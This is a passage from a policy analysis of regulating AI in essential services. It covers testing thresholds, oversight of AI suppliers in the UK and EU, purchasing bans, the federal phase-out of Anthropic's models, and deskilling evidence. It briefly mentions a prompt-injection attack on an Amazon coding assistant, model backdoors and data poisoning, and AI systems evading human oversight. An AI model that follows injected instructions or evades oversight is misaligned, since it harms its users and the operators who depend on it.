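Even a well-written rule can require evidence that takes too long to collect. Suppose the law lets the benefits agent work without approval once the office shows, with 95% confidence, that the agent makes a harmful error in fewer than 1 in 10,000 cases. The agent handles 200 cases a day, and officials check every one.

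If the true error rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The office needs enough cases that an agent with an error rate of 1 in 10,000 would have only a 5% chance of handling them all without a mistake, which takes about 30,000 cases. The rule of three, a statistical shortcut, gives the same number by dividing 3 by the error rate.

At 200 cases a day, the test takes 150 days, but the supplier replaces the model every 120 days. By then the office has checked only 24,000 cases. Even if the agent has made no errors, the office can show only that the agent's error rate is below about 1 in 8,000. The test then starts again with the new model, so no version qualifies for the wider permission.

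A good agent can also fail the test through bad luck. If its true error rate is 1 in 30,000, a third of the legal limit, it has only a 37% chance of completing 30,000 cases without an error. The law could allow one error, but the office would then need about 47,000 cases, which would take 237 days.

There are three plausible remedies, and each requires an extra assumption.

| Approach | Days of testing | Days of wider permission | What has to be true |
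|---|---|---|---|
| One office tests each model | 150 | 0 | The cases are independent |
| Ten offices pool their cases | 15 | 105 per model | The offices use the agent in the same way on similar claims |
| The office keeps one model for a year | 150 | 215 | The supplier keeps the old model available and secure |
| Cases from earlier models count half | 90 for the second model, falling towards 30 | 30, rising towards 90 | The new model is about as reliable as the old one |

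Pooling cases across offices is the fastest option. Ten offices with 200 cases each a day reach 30,000 in 15 days. However, each office contributes only 3,000 cases, enough to show only that its own error rate is below 1 in 1,000. An office with unusual claims, such as many from seasonal farm workers, could therefore have a much higher error rate than the group. The cases may also not be fully independent. If the agent misapplies a rule about shared housing, it can make the same mistake in every office on the same day. Pooling works best if the offices use identical software and the regulator checks unusual types of claim separately.

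If the office freezes a model for a year, it gets 215 days of wider permission after the 150-day test. While the model is frozen, the office cannot use better ones, and the supplier may withdraw it or stop fixing its security flaws. The office can test a newer model in the background while the approved one does the work. The FDA's paper describes a similar method for medical devices, called shadow deployment, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). But because each test takes so long, the supplier would have to keep some models available for over a year, which a small benefits office may be unable to negotiate.

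Carrying over evidence from earlier models is the most appealing remedy and the easiest to abuse. Suppose each case from an earlier model counts half as much as a new one. The first model's 24,000 error-free cases count as 12,000, so the second needs 18,000 more, which takes 90 days. If there are still no errors, the third needs 60 days and the fourth 45. But there is no statistical reason to count old cases at a half instead of a tenth. A new model can be better on average and still make a dangerous mistake that the old one never made.

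The office would do better to carry over the cases themselves. It can save 30,000 claims with their correct outcomes and run each new model on all of them, perhaps in a day. Officials have already checked the old model's decisions, so they need to examine only the claims that the new model decides differently. If the two models disagree on 2% of claims, officials have 600 to check. The office must keep the saved claims secret from the supplier, who could otherwise train the model on them, and must regularly replace some with recent ones. It would also still need a short live trial, because saved claims cannot show how an agent would behave over weeks working alone.

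A sensible rule could combine these methods. Ten offices could pool their cases to approve the first model and build the collection of saved claims. Later models would have to pass a test on the saved claims and then complete a live trial of a few weeks. The agent would lose its wider permission if random checks found more than a set number of harmful errors.

All this depends on someone recognising an error. If the officials miss half of the harmful errors, 30,000 apparently perfect cases show only that the rate of harmful errors is below 1 in 5,000. Checking that many cases at five minutes each also takes 2,500 hours of staff time. An office could use another AI model to do the checking, but that model would need testing too. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) points out that the FDA's guidance on change control plans sets no thresholds for validating models used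 this way.

### Whether regulators and operators can cope

Rules that change need regulators who can keep up with the evidence. If a country had 300 operators of essential services, each using five AI systems that needed a two-day review twice a year, its regulator would need about 27 full-time inspectors. A large country can afford them but may struggle to hire people who understand both language models and water treatment. The FCA brought in an outside company for its trials, and Freyer and colleagues doubt that the organisations that assess medical devices in Europe have the capacity for faster reviews.

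The FDA's experience suggests that even a well-resourced regulator can be slow. The agency first proposed change control plans in a 2019 discussion paper and published its final guidance on them for AI devices in December 2024. Covington's lawyers think formal policy on generative AI could also take years. The FDA now has more than 500 comments to consider, and they offer competing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

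A law can allow for delays by specifying what happens when the regulator is late. If permissions stay narrow until the regulator approves wider ones, a staff shortage delays useful tools but doesn't expose the public to new risks. The FDA's plans save the regulator more work, because manufacturers run the agreed tests themselves and keep the records for inspectors. That approach needs random audits and serious penalties for cheating. It also suits a medical device company better than a small water utility, which may need a shared testing service.

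Operators raise a different objection, that they cannot invest if the rules keep changing. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that a framework that is too strict or too loose could discourage investment and delay patients' access to useful tools. EU lawmakers likewise chose fixed start dates for the high-risk rules rather than tying those dates to the completion of technical standards.

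But a rule can change and still be predictable. A manufacturer with an approved predetermined change control plan knows which updates it can make and what tests they must pass, so it has more certainty than it would under a law that required a new decision for each update. A benefits office would have the same certainty if it knew exactly which results would widen or narrow its agent's permissions. Regulators could give six months' notice of other changes, except in emergencies. The office could still lose a permission it relied on, so it would have to keep enough trained officials to take back the work.

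## The case for supervising the companies that supply AI

Even well-designed rules on operators leave regulators checking one organisation at a time. A fourth group would start with the suppliers, because thousands of operators depend on a few of them. If 300 operators run 1,500 AI systems on models and cloud services from six companies, a regulator can put a question about a new model to six suppliers instead of 300 operators. The suppliers are also more likely to know the answer, because they know what they changed when, for example, a hospital notices its AI assistant behaving differently.

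Suppliers also control risks that operators cannot. They decide when to withdraw a model, how to protect the servers it runs on and which customers to reconnect first after an outage. A large bank can negotiate over some of this, but a small water utility usually has to accept the standard contract. Even a utility that chooses its supplier carefully may not know that the local hospital and electricity company use the same one.

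Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, reports some figures on this dependence in finance from a survey by the Bank of England and the FCA. The 53% figure does not show how many suppliers the firms use in total, and the case for supervising suppliers is much stronger if there are five than if there are fifty.

### The UK's critical third parties

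Since July 2026, UK regulators have directly overseen a few suppliers to the financial sector, known as critical third parties. Under section 312L of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, the Treasury can designate a supplier only if disruption to its services could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. The Treasury must consider how far essential activities depend on those services and how many financial firms use them. It usually acts on a recommendation from the Bank of England, the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and insurers.

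A model that writes marketing emails for 200 banks would probably fail this test, because the banks could manage without it for a month. A model that screens payments for fraud at the six largest banks might pass, if payments stop whenever the model stops working.

The duties are mostly about keeping a service running. A cloud company that hosted the fraud-screening model would have to manage the risks to it, including those from its own subcontractors. It would run scenario tests of severe but plausible disruptions, such as losing a data centre on the day most people are paid. In a serious incident, it would send the regulators and the affected banks an initial report, then updates, then a final report on the causes. It would also regularly assess how well it meets the rules and send the results to the regulators.

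According to the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*, the regulators can gather information, assess resilience, and make and enforce rules specifically for these suppliers. They can also order a supplier to take or stop specific actions, censure it publicly and, as a last resort, restrict or ban its services to financial firms. The Act gives them no power to fine suppliers, so they have few penalties between public censure and a ban. They could hardly ban a large cloud company without causing the disruption they want to prevent. The regulators' influence therefore depends largely on how much suppliers care about their reputation with banks.

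### Nine companies, none of them for AI models

The rules took effect on 1 January 2025, but they apply to a company only after the Treasury designates it, as Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* explains. They applied to no company until 13 July 2026, when the first four designations took effect, for companies in the Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle groups. Wraight (2026) reports in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* that the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 on 17 November.

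None of the nine companies is on the list because of its AI models. Google and Microsoft sell access to models through their clouds, but the regulators oversee only the specific services on which the financial system depends. A bank that rents a model from either company therefore can't assume that a regulator has looked at that model.

The House of Commons Treasury Committee had called for designating major AI suppliers as well as cloud companies. The law firm HSF Kramer reports that the committee's chair, Meg Hillier, welcomed the July decision and thought the government might eventually need to designate specific AI firms. The Mills Review, an independent study for the FCA, predicts that much of the critical infrastructure of financial services will run on AI by 2030. From 18 March 2027, new reporting rules on incidents and outside suppliers should help regulators see whether many firms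 depend on the same AI developer.

Designating a developer would solve only part of the problem, because the regime is about whether a service stays available. A model could be available all year and still wrongly refuse people loans. The regulators would clearly have grounds to act if a faulty update halted payments, but weaker grounds if it only made the model slightly worse at recognising fraud. The Treasury wrote in a letter to the committee that designation "does not imply any judgement on the quality, security or reliability" of a supplier's services.

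### The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act

The EU has a similar regime under its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. Its first list of companies to be supervised, from November 2025, has 19 companies, including cloud, telecoms and data suppliers but no specialist developer of AI models. The two regimes differ most in what regulators can do when a supplier resists.

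| | UK | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Companies designated | Four in July 2026, nine by November | 19 in November 2025 |
| Who designates them | The Treasury | The three EU authorities for banking, insurance and markets |
| Main grounds | A disruption could threaten financial stability or confidence | Similar, plus how hard the supplier would be to replace |
| Who oversees them | Three regulators jointly | One of the three authorities, as lead overseer |
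| If a supplier withholds information | Public censure or limits on its services | Daily penalties of up to 1% of average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months |
| If a supplier refuses to reduce a risk | Regulators can give it a binding order | The overseer can publicise the refusal, and national regulators can ultimately make financial firms stop using the supplier |

The EU penalty could reach €1 million a day for a supplier with a turnover of €36.5 billion a year (€100 million a day), which gives the supplier a good reason to let inspectors in. But the EU's overseer can only recommend that the supplier make changes, while the UK's regulators can order it to.

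DORA also stops financial firms from using a designated supplier based outside the EU unless the supplier sets up an EU subsidiary within twelve months of being designated. This could be useful if the EU designates an AI developer from California or China, since regulators would have a local company to inspect. The UK and EU authorities have agreed to share information, so a supplier on both lists may not have to provide all the same information twice.

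### Suppliers to hospitals and utilities

Neither regime covers a hospital or a waterworks. The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would extend the idea by letting 12 sector regulators designate critical suppliers, according to ADS's *Updating the UK's cyber security regulations*. In October 2026 the government said in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* that it would consider strengthening the bill against AI systems that evade human oversight. It also planned to look at how organisations could report near misses.

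Days later the government proposed a clause that alarmed some critics. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes the clause as letting ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and require them to test their models. A developer could become a critical supplier because an energy company used its model.

Smith points out that Britain has no general-purpose AI developer of its own and needs quick access to foreign models. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. She blames regulatory friction, though we can't tell from these two figures how much of the delay regulation caused. A delay of a few months could matter a great deal to a security team trying to find flaws before attackers do, but would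 matter little to a utility that uses a model to schedule repairs.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

Any law on suppliers needs a test for which ones it covers. One option is a test based on a feature of the model, usually the amount of computing power used to train it. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, argues that such tests become outdated too quickly and that governments should regulate large AI developers as companies.

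Their main example is SB 1047, a California bill that would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. In September 2024, the month the governor vetoed it, OpenAI released o1-mini, which illustrates the gap Xavier describes in such thresholds. This small model was better than many leading models at mathematics and coding but almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. Counting the operations is also difficult. Lawmakers would have to decide whether to include failed training runs, or the computing power that another model used to generate training data. Developers could exploit those rules to stay just under the threshold.

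Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest covering any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to spend that much this year. Companies change more slowly than models, and legislators can follow their spending more easily. A developer might try to split its spending between subsidiaries, but banking and labour law already have ways of treating companies under common control as one.

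Supporters of supervision compare AI developers to banks and contrast both with drug companies. Once a pill has left the factory, its maker rarely does anything that makes it more dangerous, so it makes sense to approve each drug. A failure in a bank's internal processes can make a safe product risky overnight. An AI service is more like the bank's product, because the supplier keeps changing it and has to keep defending it against attacks.

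Regulating the company also avoids having to define what counts as a new model. Under the EU's AI Act, much depends on whether a change counts as a substantial modification. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead have developers regularly disclose any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies they had found, and how they had tested for them. Between these reports, developers would disclose major decisions that could make their systems much more capable or dangerous, whether or not they called the result a new model. The paper doesn't commit to particular duties, but describes possibilities ranging from disclosure to inspections as intensive as those at nuclear power stations.

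Spending is a poor guide to which AI companies essential services depend on, though it is a reasonable guide to which ones are building the most advanced AI. A firm that spends $50 million a year adapting other companies' models could supply most of a country's hospitals and still fall far below the threshold, while a developer that spends $2 billion could have no hospital customers. For essential services, the UK's approach of looking at who depends on a supplier seems better, although regulators need good records of who uses what.

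Ball and Ramakrishnan are also wary of regulating use. They criticise a Texas bill, HB 1709, under which a small business might have needed to assess the impact of advertising a job on social media, because an algorithm would decide who saw the advertisement. This is a good argument against covering every consequential decision in the economy, but it is less persuasive against rules for a limited list of power companies, hospitals and banks. They also accept that some rules on use may be justified.

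### Designating AI as critical infrastructure

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, proposed a broader approach in August 2026. The group wants the president to designate AI as a critical infrastructure sector, alongside existing sectors such as energy and water. The sector would include model developers, data centres, makers of AI chips and the platforms that deliver AI to customers.

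ARI's *The Invisible Backbone* applies a four-part test that CISA proposed for new sectors:

- The sector's assets have to provide a common function to the economy, government or society.
- A disruption would have to do debilitating harm to security, the economy, or public health or safety.
- Existing rules and institutions must not already manage the risks adequately.
- The sector has to benefit from the coordination that a designation brings.

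ARI argues that AI passes the test because government and industry already rely on it, because a flaw in one widely used model can affect everything built on it, and because no agency has authority over these risks as a whole. One of its examples is a July 2025 attack on an Amazon coding assistant with 964,000 installations. The attacker got malicious instructions into the official product, and only a syntax error stopped them from running.

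The third condition is the hardest to meet. In 2024, the White House declined to add space systems and the bioeconomy as sectors. Officials said space was already part of so many sectors that a separate one made little sense, and that the risks of the bioeconomy were not distinctive enough. The objection to space could also apply to AI, which is spreading through many sectors. ARI replies that space already had regulators for its main functions, and that some threats to AI, such as the poisoning of training data, have no equivalent elsewhere.

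Designation would give the sector a lead federal agency and make its companies report serious cyber incidents under a 2022 law. The agency would identify the most important companies and work with them on security standards. However, ARI separately asks Congress to help create enforceable standards, so designation alone might do little more than improve coordination.

Most of these measures would protect AI companies from spies, saboteurs and power cuts. That would help a hospital that needs its AI assistant to stay online, but it would not make the assistant's advice more accurate.

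### Government purchasing

Governments can also influence suppliers by deciding what public bodies and infrastructure companies may buy. A purchasing ban can work even on a foreign company that would refuse inspection, because the government enforces it against the buyer.

In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees recommended barring Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, the chairs consider the models a security risk and warn that removing them later would take years. They also want the government to build up American alternatives. Companies choose the Chinese models partly because they are cheap and easy to customise, so a ban without good alternatives could be expensive for small operators.

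A model's country of origin is a crude guide to its safety. An American model can recommend the wrong chlorine dose as easily as a Chinese one. Banning models by country makes more sense as a defence against a hidden backdoor that ordinary tests would probably miss, particularly if the developer's government could pressure the developer to add one.

British ministers want a broader power over individual suppliers. *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers* (Martin, 2026) describes amendments to the same cyber bill that would cover energy, water, transport and health. A minister could order a company to stop buying from a supplier, or to disable or remove equipment it has already installed. The public notice would have to name the company that received the order but not the supplier. Secrecy might prevent a hostile supplier from reacting, but other utilities could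 keep buying the same product without knowing the government considered it dangerous.

Purchasing rules can also set conditions for suppliers. For example, a health service could buy only from companies that announce updates in advance and keep old versions available for a year. A national health service has enough buying power to get these terms, but a single clinic may not.

### Models without a supplier to supervise

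Supervising suppliers works poorly for models that users can download. The developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and a hospital can copy them to its own computers. The developer may not know that the hospital has a copy. If someone later discovers a dangerous flaw, the developer can publish a corrected version but cannot recall the copies already downloaded.

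A regulator could still supervise a software company that adapts an open-weight model for hospitals, or a cloud company that runs it for them. If a hospital's own technicians install the model, the hospital is the only organisation the regulator can easily reach. Smith says the proposed British clause could cover developers of open-weight models, but a foreign developer that gives its model away has little to lose by ignoring British inspectors. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer for dangerous systems behind the frontier.

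However, a hospital that downloads a model avoids some of the risks that make supervision necessary. The model keeps working if its developer goes bankrupt, and it changes only when the hospital changes it. The hospital therefore has less need for a regulator to check the developer's outage plans, but it has to do more of the testing and repair itself.

### Complacent operators and entrenched suppliers

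Supervision could also make operators less careful if they assume that a designated supplier is safe. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) states that firms must still check their suppliers and plan for disruption. The law firm Lewis Silkin also warns firms not to treat designation as a substitute for their own work.

Supervising suppliers could leave customers worse off if banks stop practising their fallbacks. Suppose, using invented figures, that a supplier has a serious outage once every five years and a bank's fallback fails one time in ten. The bank's service then stops about once in 50 years. If supervision halves the number of outages, but the bank stops practising and its fallback fails half the time, the service stops about once in 20 years. A regulator can guard against this by making banks rehearse an outage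 with the supplier.

Another objection is that supervision could entrench the largest suppliers. A company with thousands of compliance staff can take on new duties more easily than a smaller rival, and banks may treat a place on the list as a mark of quality despite the Treasury's disclaimer. The help ARI proposes for the AI sector, such as faster building permits, could also strengthen the companies that already dominate it.

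High thresholds reduce this danger. Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion test would spare start-ups, and the Treasury expects to designate only a small number of suppliers. Supervision fees based on each supplier's revenue from financial firms would be fairer than a flat fee, which would fall most heavily on the smallest designated companies. UK authorities are asking for views until 19 January 2027 on how to recover their costs, according to Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026).

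## Whether a service can stop relying on AI

A government that bans a supplier assumes that operators can manage without its product. Supporters of early limits expect services to find AI very hard to give up once they have organised their work around it. Both could be right, because a service may be able to switch models easily and still be unable to work without one.

Three kinds of lock-in could stop the water utility from switching off the AI scheduler that assigns its repair crews. Technical lock-in comes from the scheduler's data and its connections to other software, such as the map of the mains and the crews' phones. Organisational lock-in comes from staffing and procedures, for example if the utility has cut its scheduling team from ten people to two. Human lock-in occurs when those two can no longer plan a day's repairs well themselves. An engineer might restore an old connection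 in an afternoon, but hiring and training eight schedulers takes far longer.

### Replacing one model with another

Software usually reaches a general-purpose model through an application programming interface (API), which sends text to the supplier and returns the answer. Suppliers' APIs are similar, so an engineer can sometimes change models by editing a few settings. Switching takes more work if the utility has written long instructions to suit one model's behavior, or if other programs need its answers in a particular format.

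On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered every US federal agency to phase out Anthropic's products within six months. The Pentagon had rejected contract terms that Anthropic insisted on to keep its Claude models out of mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Three large departments stopped using the products the Monday after the order, according to Daily Sabah's *US govt agencies move to cease Anthropic use after recent dispute* (2026). Most of the details below come from FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting*.

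| Agency | Use of Claude | Response to the order |
|---|---|---|
| State Department | A chatbot that thousands of staff use to summarise, draft and translate | Switched to an OpenAI model within three days |
| Treasury | Coding help for about 100 engineers | Moved them to OpenAI and Google tools within days |
| Health and Human Services (HHS) | General access for staff | Cut off access at once and pointed staff to ChatGPT and Gemini |
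| Office of Personnel Management | An early trial in summarising and drafting | Stopped almost immediately and expected no disruption |
| NASA | Two chatbots, one in a pilot and one planned | Promised to meet the six-month limit |

A Treasury spokesman told FedScoop that the engineers' move had "proceeded easily". The State Department had an advantage because, according to an anonymous source, it had designed its chatbot to work with several models. But Defense One's *StateChat users move to older AI model as State dumps Anthropic* (2026) reports that the new model's training data ended in May 2024, 13 months earlier than Claude's. That hardly matters for polishing a memo, but benefits office staff who asked such a model about eligibility could get outdated rules.

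Some staff expected to lose more. One employee of the FDA, which is part of HHS, feared that the decision would "basically wipe out 18 months of efforts", according to NOTUS's *HHS Tells Employees to Stop Using Anthropic’s Claude*. HHS also told its divisions to work out which of their systems depended on Anthropic and what could replace them, which suggests that it did not already know.

The civilian agencies never finished removing Anthropic's models. A federal court paused the order on 26 March, and the GSA (2026), the agency that handles much of the government's purchasing, restored the models to its own services. These cases therefore show how quickly an agency can switch off a model or find a substitute for simple work, but they are much weaker evidence of how long a complete removal would take.

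The Pentagon finished removing Anthropic's products in about seven months. A federal appeals court upheld its ban in September, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that earlier that month, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said about 90% of the work on classified systems had moved to other models. The Pentagon had planned to finish by the end of August. It stopped using Anthropic's products only around the start of October because Claude was part of several systems, according to *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean news story that cites the BBC.

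Little of that time went into installing new models. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* cites a source close to Palantir, the company that hosted Claude on the military's classified networks, who said that swapping models was simple. The slow parts were security approvals and the software that people had built around Claude. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, said that even installing Microsoft Office there takes months. A hospital or power company has its own approval process, so it might also spend more time checking a new model than connecting it.

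An essential service could find the change harder than the Pentagon did. Kahn described Claude's role there as closer to a chatbot than an independent agent, with no connection to weapons. If a model sets pump speeds, its replacement would need testing with the actual pumps before it could safely take over. Suppliers also compete for the Pentagon's business, and OpenAI announced a deal with it within hours of the order, while a small utility might wait weeks for a supplier to respond.

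Michael, who led the Pentagon's side of the dispute and so had reason to present the move as a success, admitted that the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on a single model, whichever company made it. An operator can avoid this at little expense by keeping its instructions and test cases in its own files and occasionally trying a second supplier's model on them.

None of these agencies stopped using AI. Their experience shows that a service can often leave a supplier within months, which weakens the argument that it must choose the right one at the start. But the main argument for early limits is that working without any model is harder than changing suppliers.

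### The comparison with telephone equipment

The two House chairs who want to keep Chinese models out of sensitive infrastructure expect removal to be much slower. They warn that removing the models would take several years and cost taxpayers billions if they became established, according to Smalley (2026), *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. Their main precedent is the removal of equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE in American telephone networks.

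That removal has gone badly. A congressional committee warned about the equipment in 2012, but carriers, mostly small and rural ones, kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked. Congress later agreed to pay for removing it and provided $1.9 billion at the end of 2020. The US telecoms regulator's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (FCC, 2026) lists the carriers' approved cost estimates as $4.98 billion. Congress did not authorise the remaining $3.08 billion until December 2024.

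With full funding, most of the carriers had until 8 May 2026 to finish. By mid-June, they had certified that the equipment was gone in 53 of 126 projects. Most of the others received extensions, and one larger company has until May 2027. The final cost is not yet known, but the regulator had approved about $1.5 billion in claims by the end of May.

Carriers blamed the funding shortfall, late deliveries, a lack of workers and bad weather. The shortfall clearly explains some of the delay. Only 13 projects were complete in December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Nearly Half of Rip and Replace Projects Done, FCC Tells Congress* (2026), so carriers finished another 40 in roughly the next six months, once the funds had reached them. But more than half still missed a deadline that came a year after the extra money arrived.

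The UK allowed more time. In July 2020, the government gave operators until the end of 2027 to remove Huawei equipment from their 5G networks. Oliver Dowden, then the digital secretary, told Parliament that this and earlier restrictions would delay 5G by two to three years and cost up to £2 billion. The government later moved the deadline for the network's core, its most sensitive part, from January to December 2023.

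The comparison supports the chairs' claim only in part. Replacing a language model doesn't require crews to climb towers in winter or equipment to arrive by ship. In the foreword to their report, published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), the chairs use "years" and "billions" to describe foreign technology in general, citing Huawei, ZTE and the Chinese drone maker DJI. For AI models, they write that replacement "can take months of work". The Pentagon's seven months fit that estimate.

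The chairs have a better argument that the models are hard to find. A company can adapt an open-weight model, rename it and build it into another product without mentioning where it came from. American agencies had a similar problem with Claude, even though nobody was hiding it. The Treasury's published list of AI uses didn't mention Claude, although about 100 engineers were using it. The Department of Veterans Affairs used Claude through another company's security tool, which accessed it through Amazon's cloud, and a buyer couldn't have told from the tool's name that Claude was in it.

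A removal order is much less of a threat to an operator that keeps a list of its models, including those inside other companies' products. Adapting a replacement with the operator's own data would add weeks or months to the switch. A more expensive model would raise costs permanently, but the operator could still switch.

The telephone comparison is stronger when the AI is inside physical equipment. If a utility has 400 control devices with built-in AI models that can't be changed through software, crews may have to visit every site to install new parts. Requiring such devices to work with their AI features disabled would cost little before a utility bought them and a great deal afterwards, so this is one of the clearer cases for acting early.

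### Staff and procedures

Organisations can come to depend on AI through ordinary management decisions. One US defence official told Vincent that staff had to run work through AI at least once before bringing it into the official's office. The official reasonably wanted people to learn a new skill. But after a few years of such rules, managers may set deadlines and staffing levels on the assumption that everyone has the tool.

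Even a change of supplier disrupts these habits. Kahn pointed out that people who have used Claude for months know which of its answers to check. With a new model, they will check for the old model's mistakes while the new one makes different ones. She expected a slightly higher risk of automation bias at first, so an operator might add extra checks for the first few weeks after a switch.

Working without AI at all is a bigger change, and how long it takes depends on how many experienced staff remain. Suppose the water utility wants its ten schedulers back and still has two. If each of them can train two recruits every six months, the utility can have six schedulers after the first six months and ten within a year. That is optimistic, because the two also have to do the daily scheduling while they teach. If both have already retired, the utility has nobody to teach recruits and has to borrow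 people from elsewhere, who don't know its network.

Going back to manual scheduling therefore becomes much harder once the last experienced people leave, which may be years after the AI arrives. A government could prevent this without banning AI scheduling by requiring each utility to keep a minimum number of people who can do the work by hand. The utility would have to pay for their wages and practice, even though it may have bought the scheduler mainly to save on wages.

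### Whether people lose the skill

The best-known evidence that people lose skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and some use an AI system that marks suspicious areas on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how well doctors who regularly used such a system performed when it was off.

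Researchers studied 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland, counting only examinations done without AI. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). In the three months afterwards, they did so in 145 of 648 (22.4%). If the two groups of patients were alike, the doctors missed adenomas in about six more patients in every hundred after AI was introduced. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

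But the patients may have differed, and Budzyń and colleagues did not assign them at random. If doctors tended to use the AI for patients who seemed more likely to have adenomas, the examinations without AI would have included fewer adenomas to find, and the detection rate would have fallen even if the doctors were as skilled as before. Seasonal changes or an existing trend could also have lowered the rate. The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the differences they had measured, but they could not adjust for the rest. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, treats the result as an early signal and found no other study with direct evidence of lost skill.

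A Norwegian trial has since found no clear loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had the AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. They recorded how often a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, a simpler measure that doesn't require a laboratory test.

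| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 with 100 to 1,000 previous examinations | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors did better with the AI. Neither group did significantly worse after losing the AI than before they had it. Six of the 13 doctors found polyps less often at the end than at the start, five more often, and two about as often. This looks more like ordinary variation than a general decline.

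However, the trial was too small to rule out a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, its margin of error allows for a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in Poland. Some of the less experienced doctors did only a few examinations in the last phase. The less experienced group had also gained more than a year's practice since the first phase, which could have hidden a loss of skill. The experienced doctors gained nothing measurable from the AI, so they may not have relied on it enough to lose any skill.

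Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI in their other examinations, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Perhaps people pay less attention while they expect help, then recover once it is permanently removed. On average, the Norwegian examinations without AI took place four to six months after those with it, so a brief dip at the start might not show in the average.

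An operator that gives up AI permanently may be able to wait a few months for its staff to recover, but one that loses AI in a power cut needs them to perform well immediately. The Polish study is closer to the second situation. If the dip in performance is real but short, it is a stronger reason for regular practice without AI than for keeping AI out altogether.

A third study, by Okumura and colleagues in Japan, is also encouraging, because detection without AI did not decline over three years. An editorial about the study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the results reassuring. Pedersen and colleagues point out, however, that doctors may improve over that much time anyway.

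All three studies concern a narrow tool that helps a doctor who still performs the whole examination. An AI scheduler or an agent that handles benefit claims can take over the entire task, so staff may get no practice at all. They could lose more skill than the doctors did, and new recruits might never acquire it. This is plausible, but colonoscopy studies cannot confirm it, and a legislature should not treat the six-point fall in Poland as a forecast of what would happen in control rooms.

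### Timing a shutdown

The most direct test is to switch the AI off and time the work. Pedersen and colleagues' design would suit an operator well. It measures the work before the AI is introduced, while staff use it, and again without it. The first measurement is the easiest to forget and the only one an operator can't make later. A regulator could reasonably require that measurement now, even if it is undecided about every other rule.

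At the water utility, an exercise might begin with an unannounced shutdown of the scheduler on an ordinary weekday. The utility would record how long staff took to notice and to produce a workable plan for the crews, and how many urgent repairs they put in the wrong order. A manager could turn the scheduler back on if someone were in danger. On another day, the utility could measure how long it takes to switch to a second supplier's model, since a good result on one test doesn't guarantee a good result on the other.

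The exercise has to last long enough for a backlog to show. Suppose 120 repair jobs come in over a ten-hour day and staff can schedule 90 by hand. A two-hour exercise would leave six jobs unscheduled, which hardly anyone would notice. After ten working days, the backlog would be 300 jobs. If only 25 of each day's jobs are urgent, staff can schedule those first and keep the water running, although customers with slow leaks will wait. The regulator should therefore decide beforehand how much of the normal service the fallback must provide, and for how long.

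Repeating the exercise each year would show whether lock-in is growing. If staff need two hours to resume work in the first year and the same in the third, there is less reason to set limits early. If they need two days by the third year, the case for early limits is strong, and the regulator has a specific weakness to correct. Comparing the results with those of similar utilities that don't use AI would help to rule out other causes, such as a wave of retirements or an ageing network.

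The exercises also give staff practice. Those who run the service by hand four times a year may keep a skill that others lose, so good results at utilities that hold regular exercises would not show that the rest are safe. A regulator could measure this effect by choosing at random which utilities hold an exercise every three months and which hold one a year. After two or three years, it could compare the groups to see how much the extra practice helps and whether it is worth the cost of requiring it at every utility.

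## Whether one failure can spread across services

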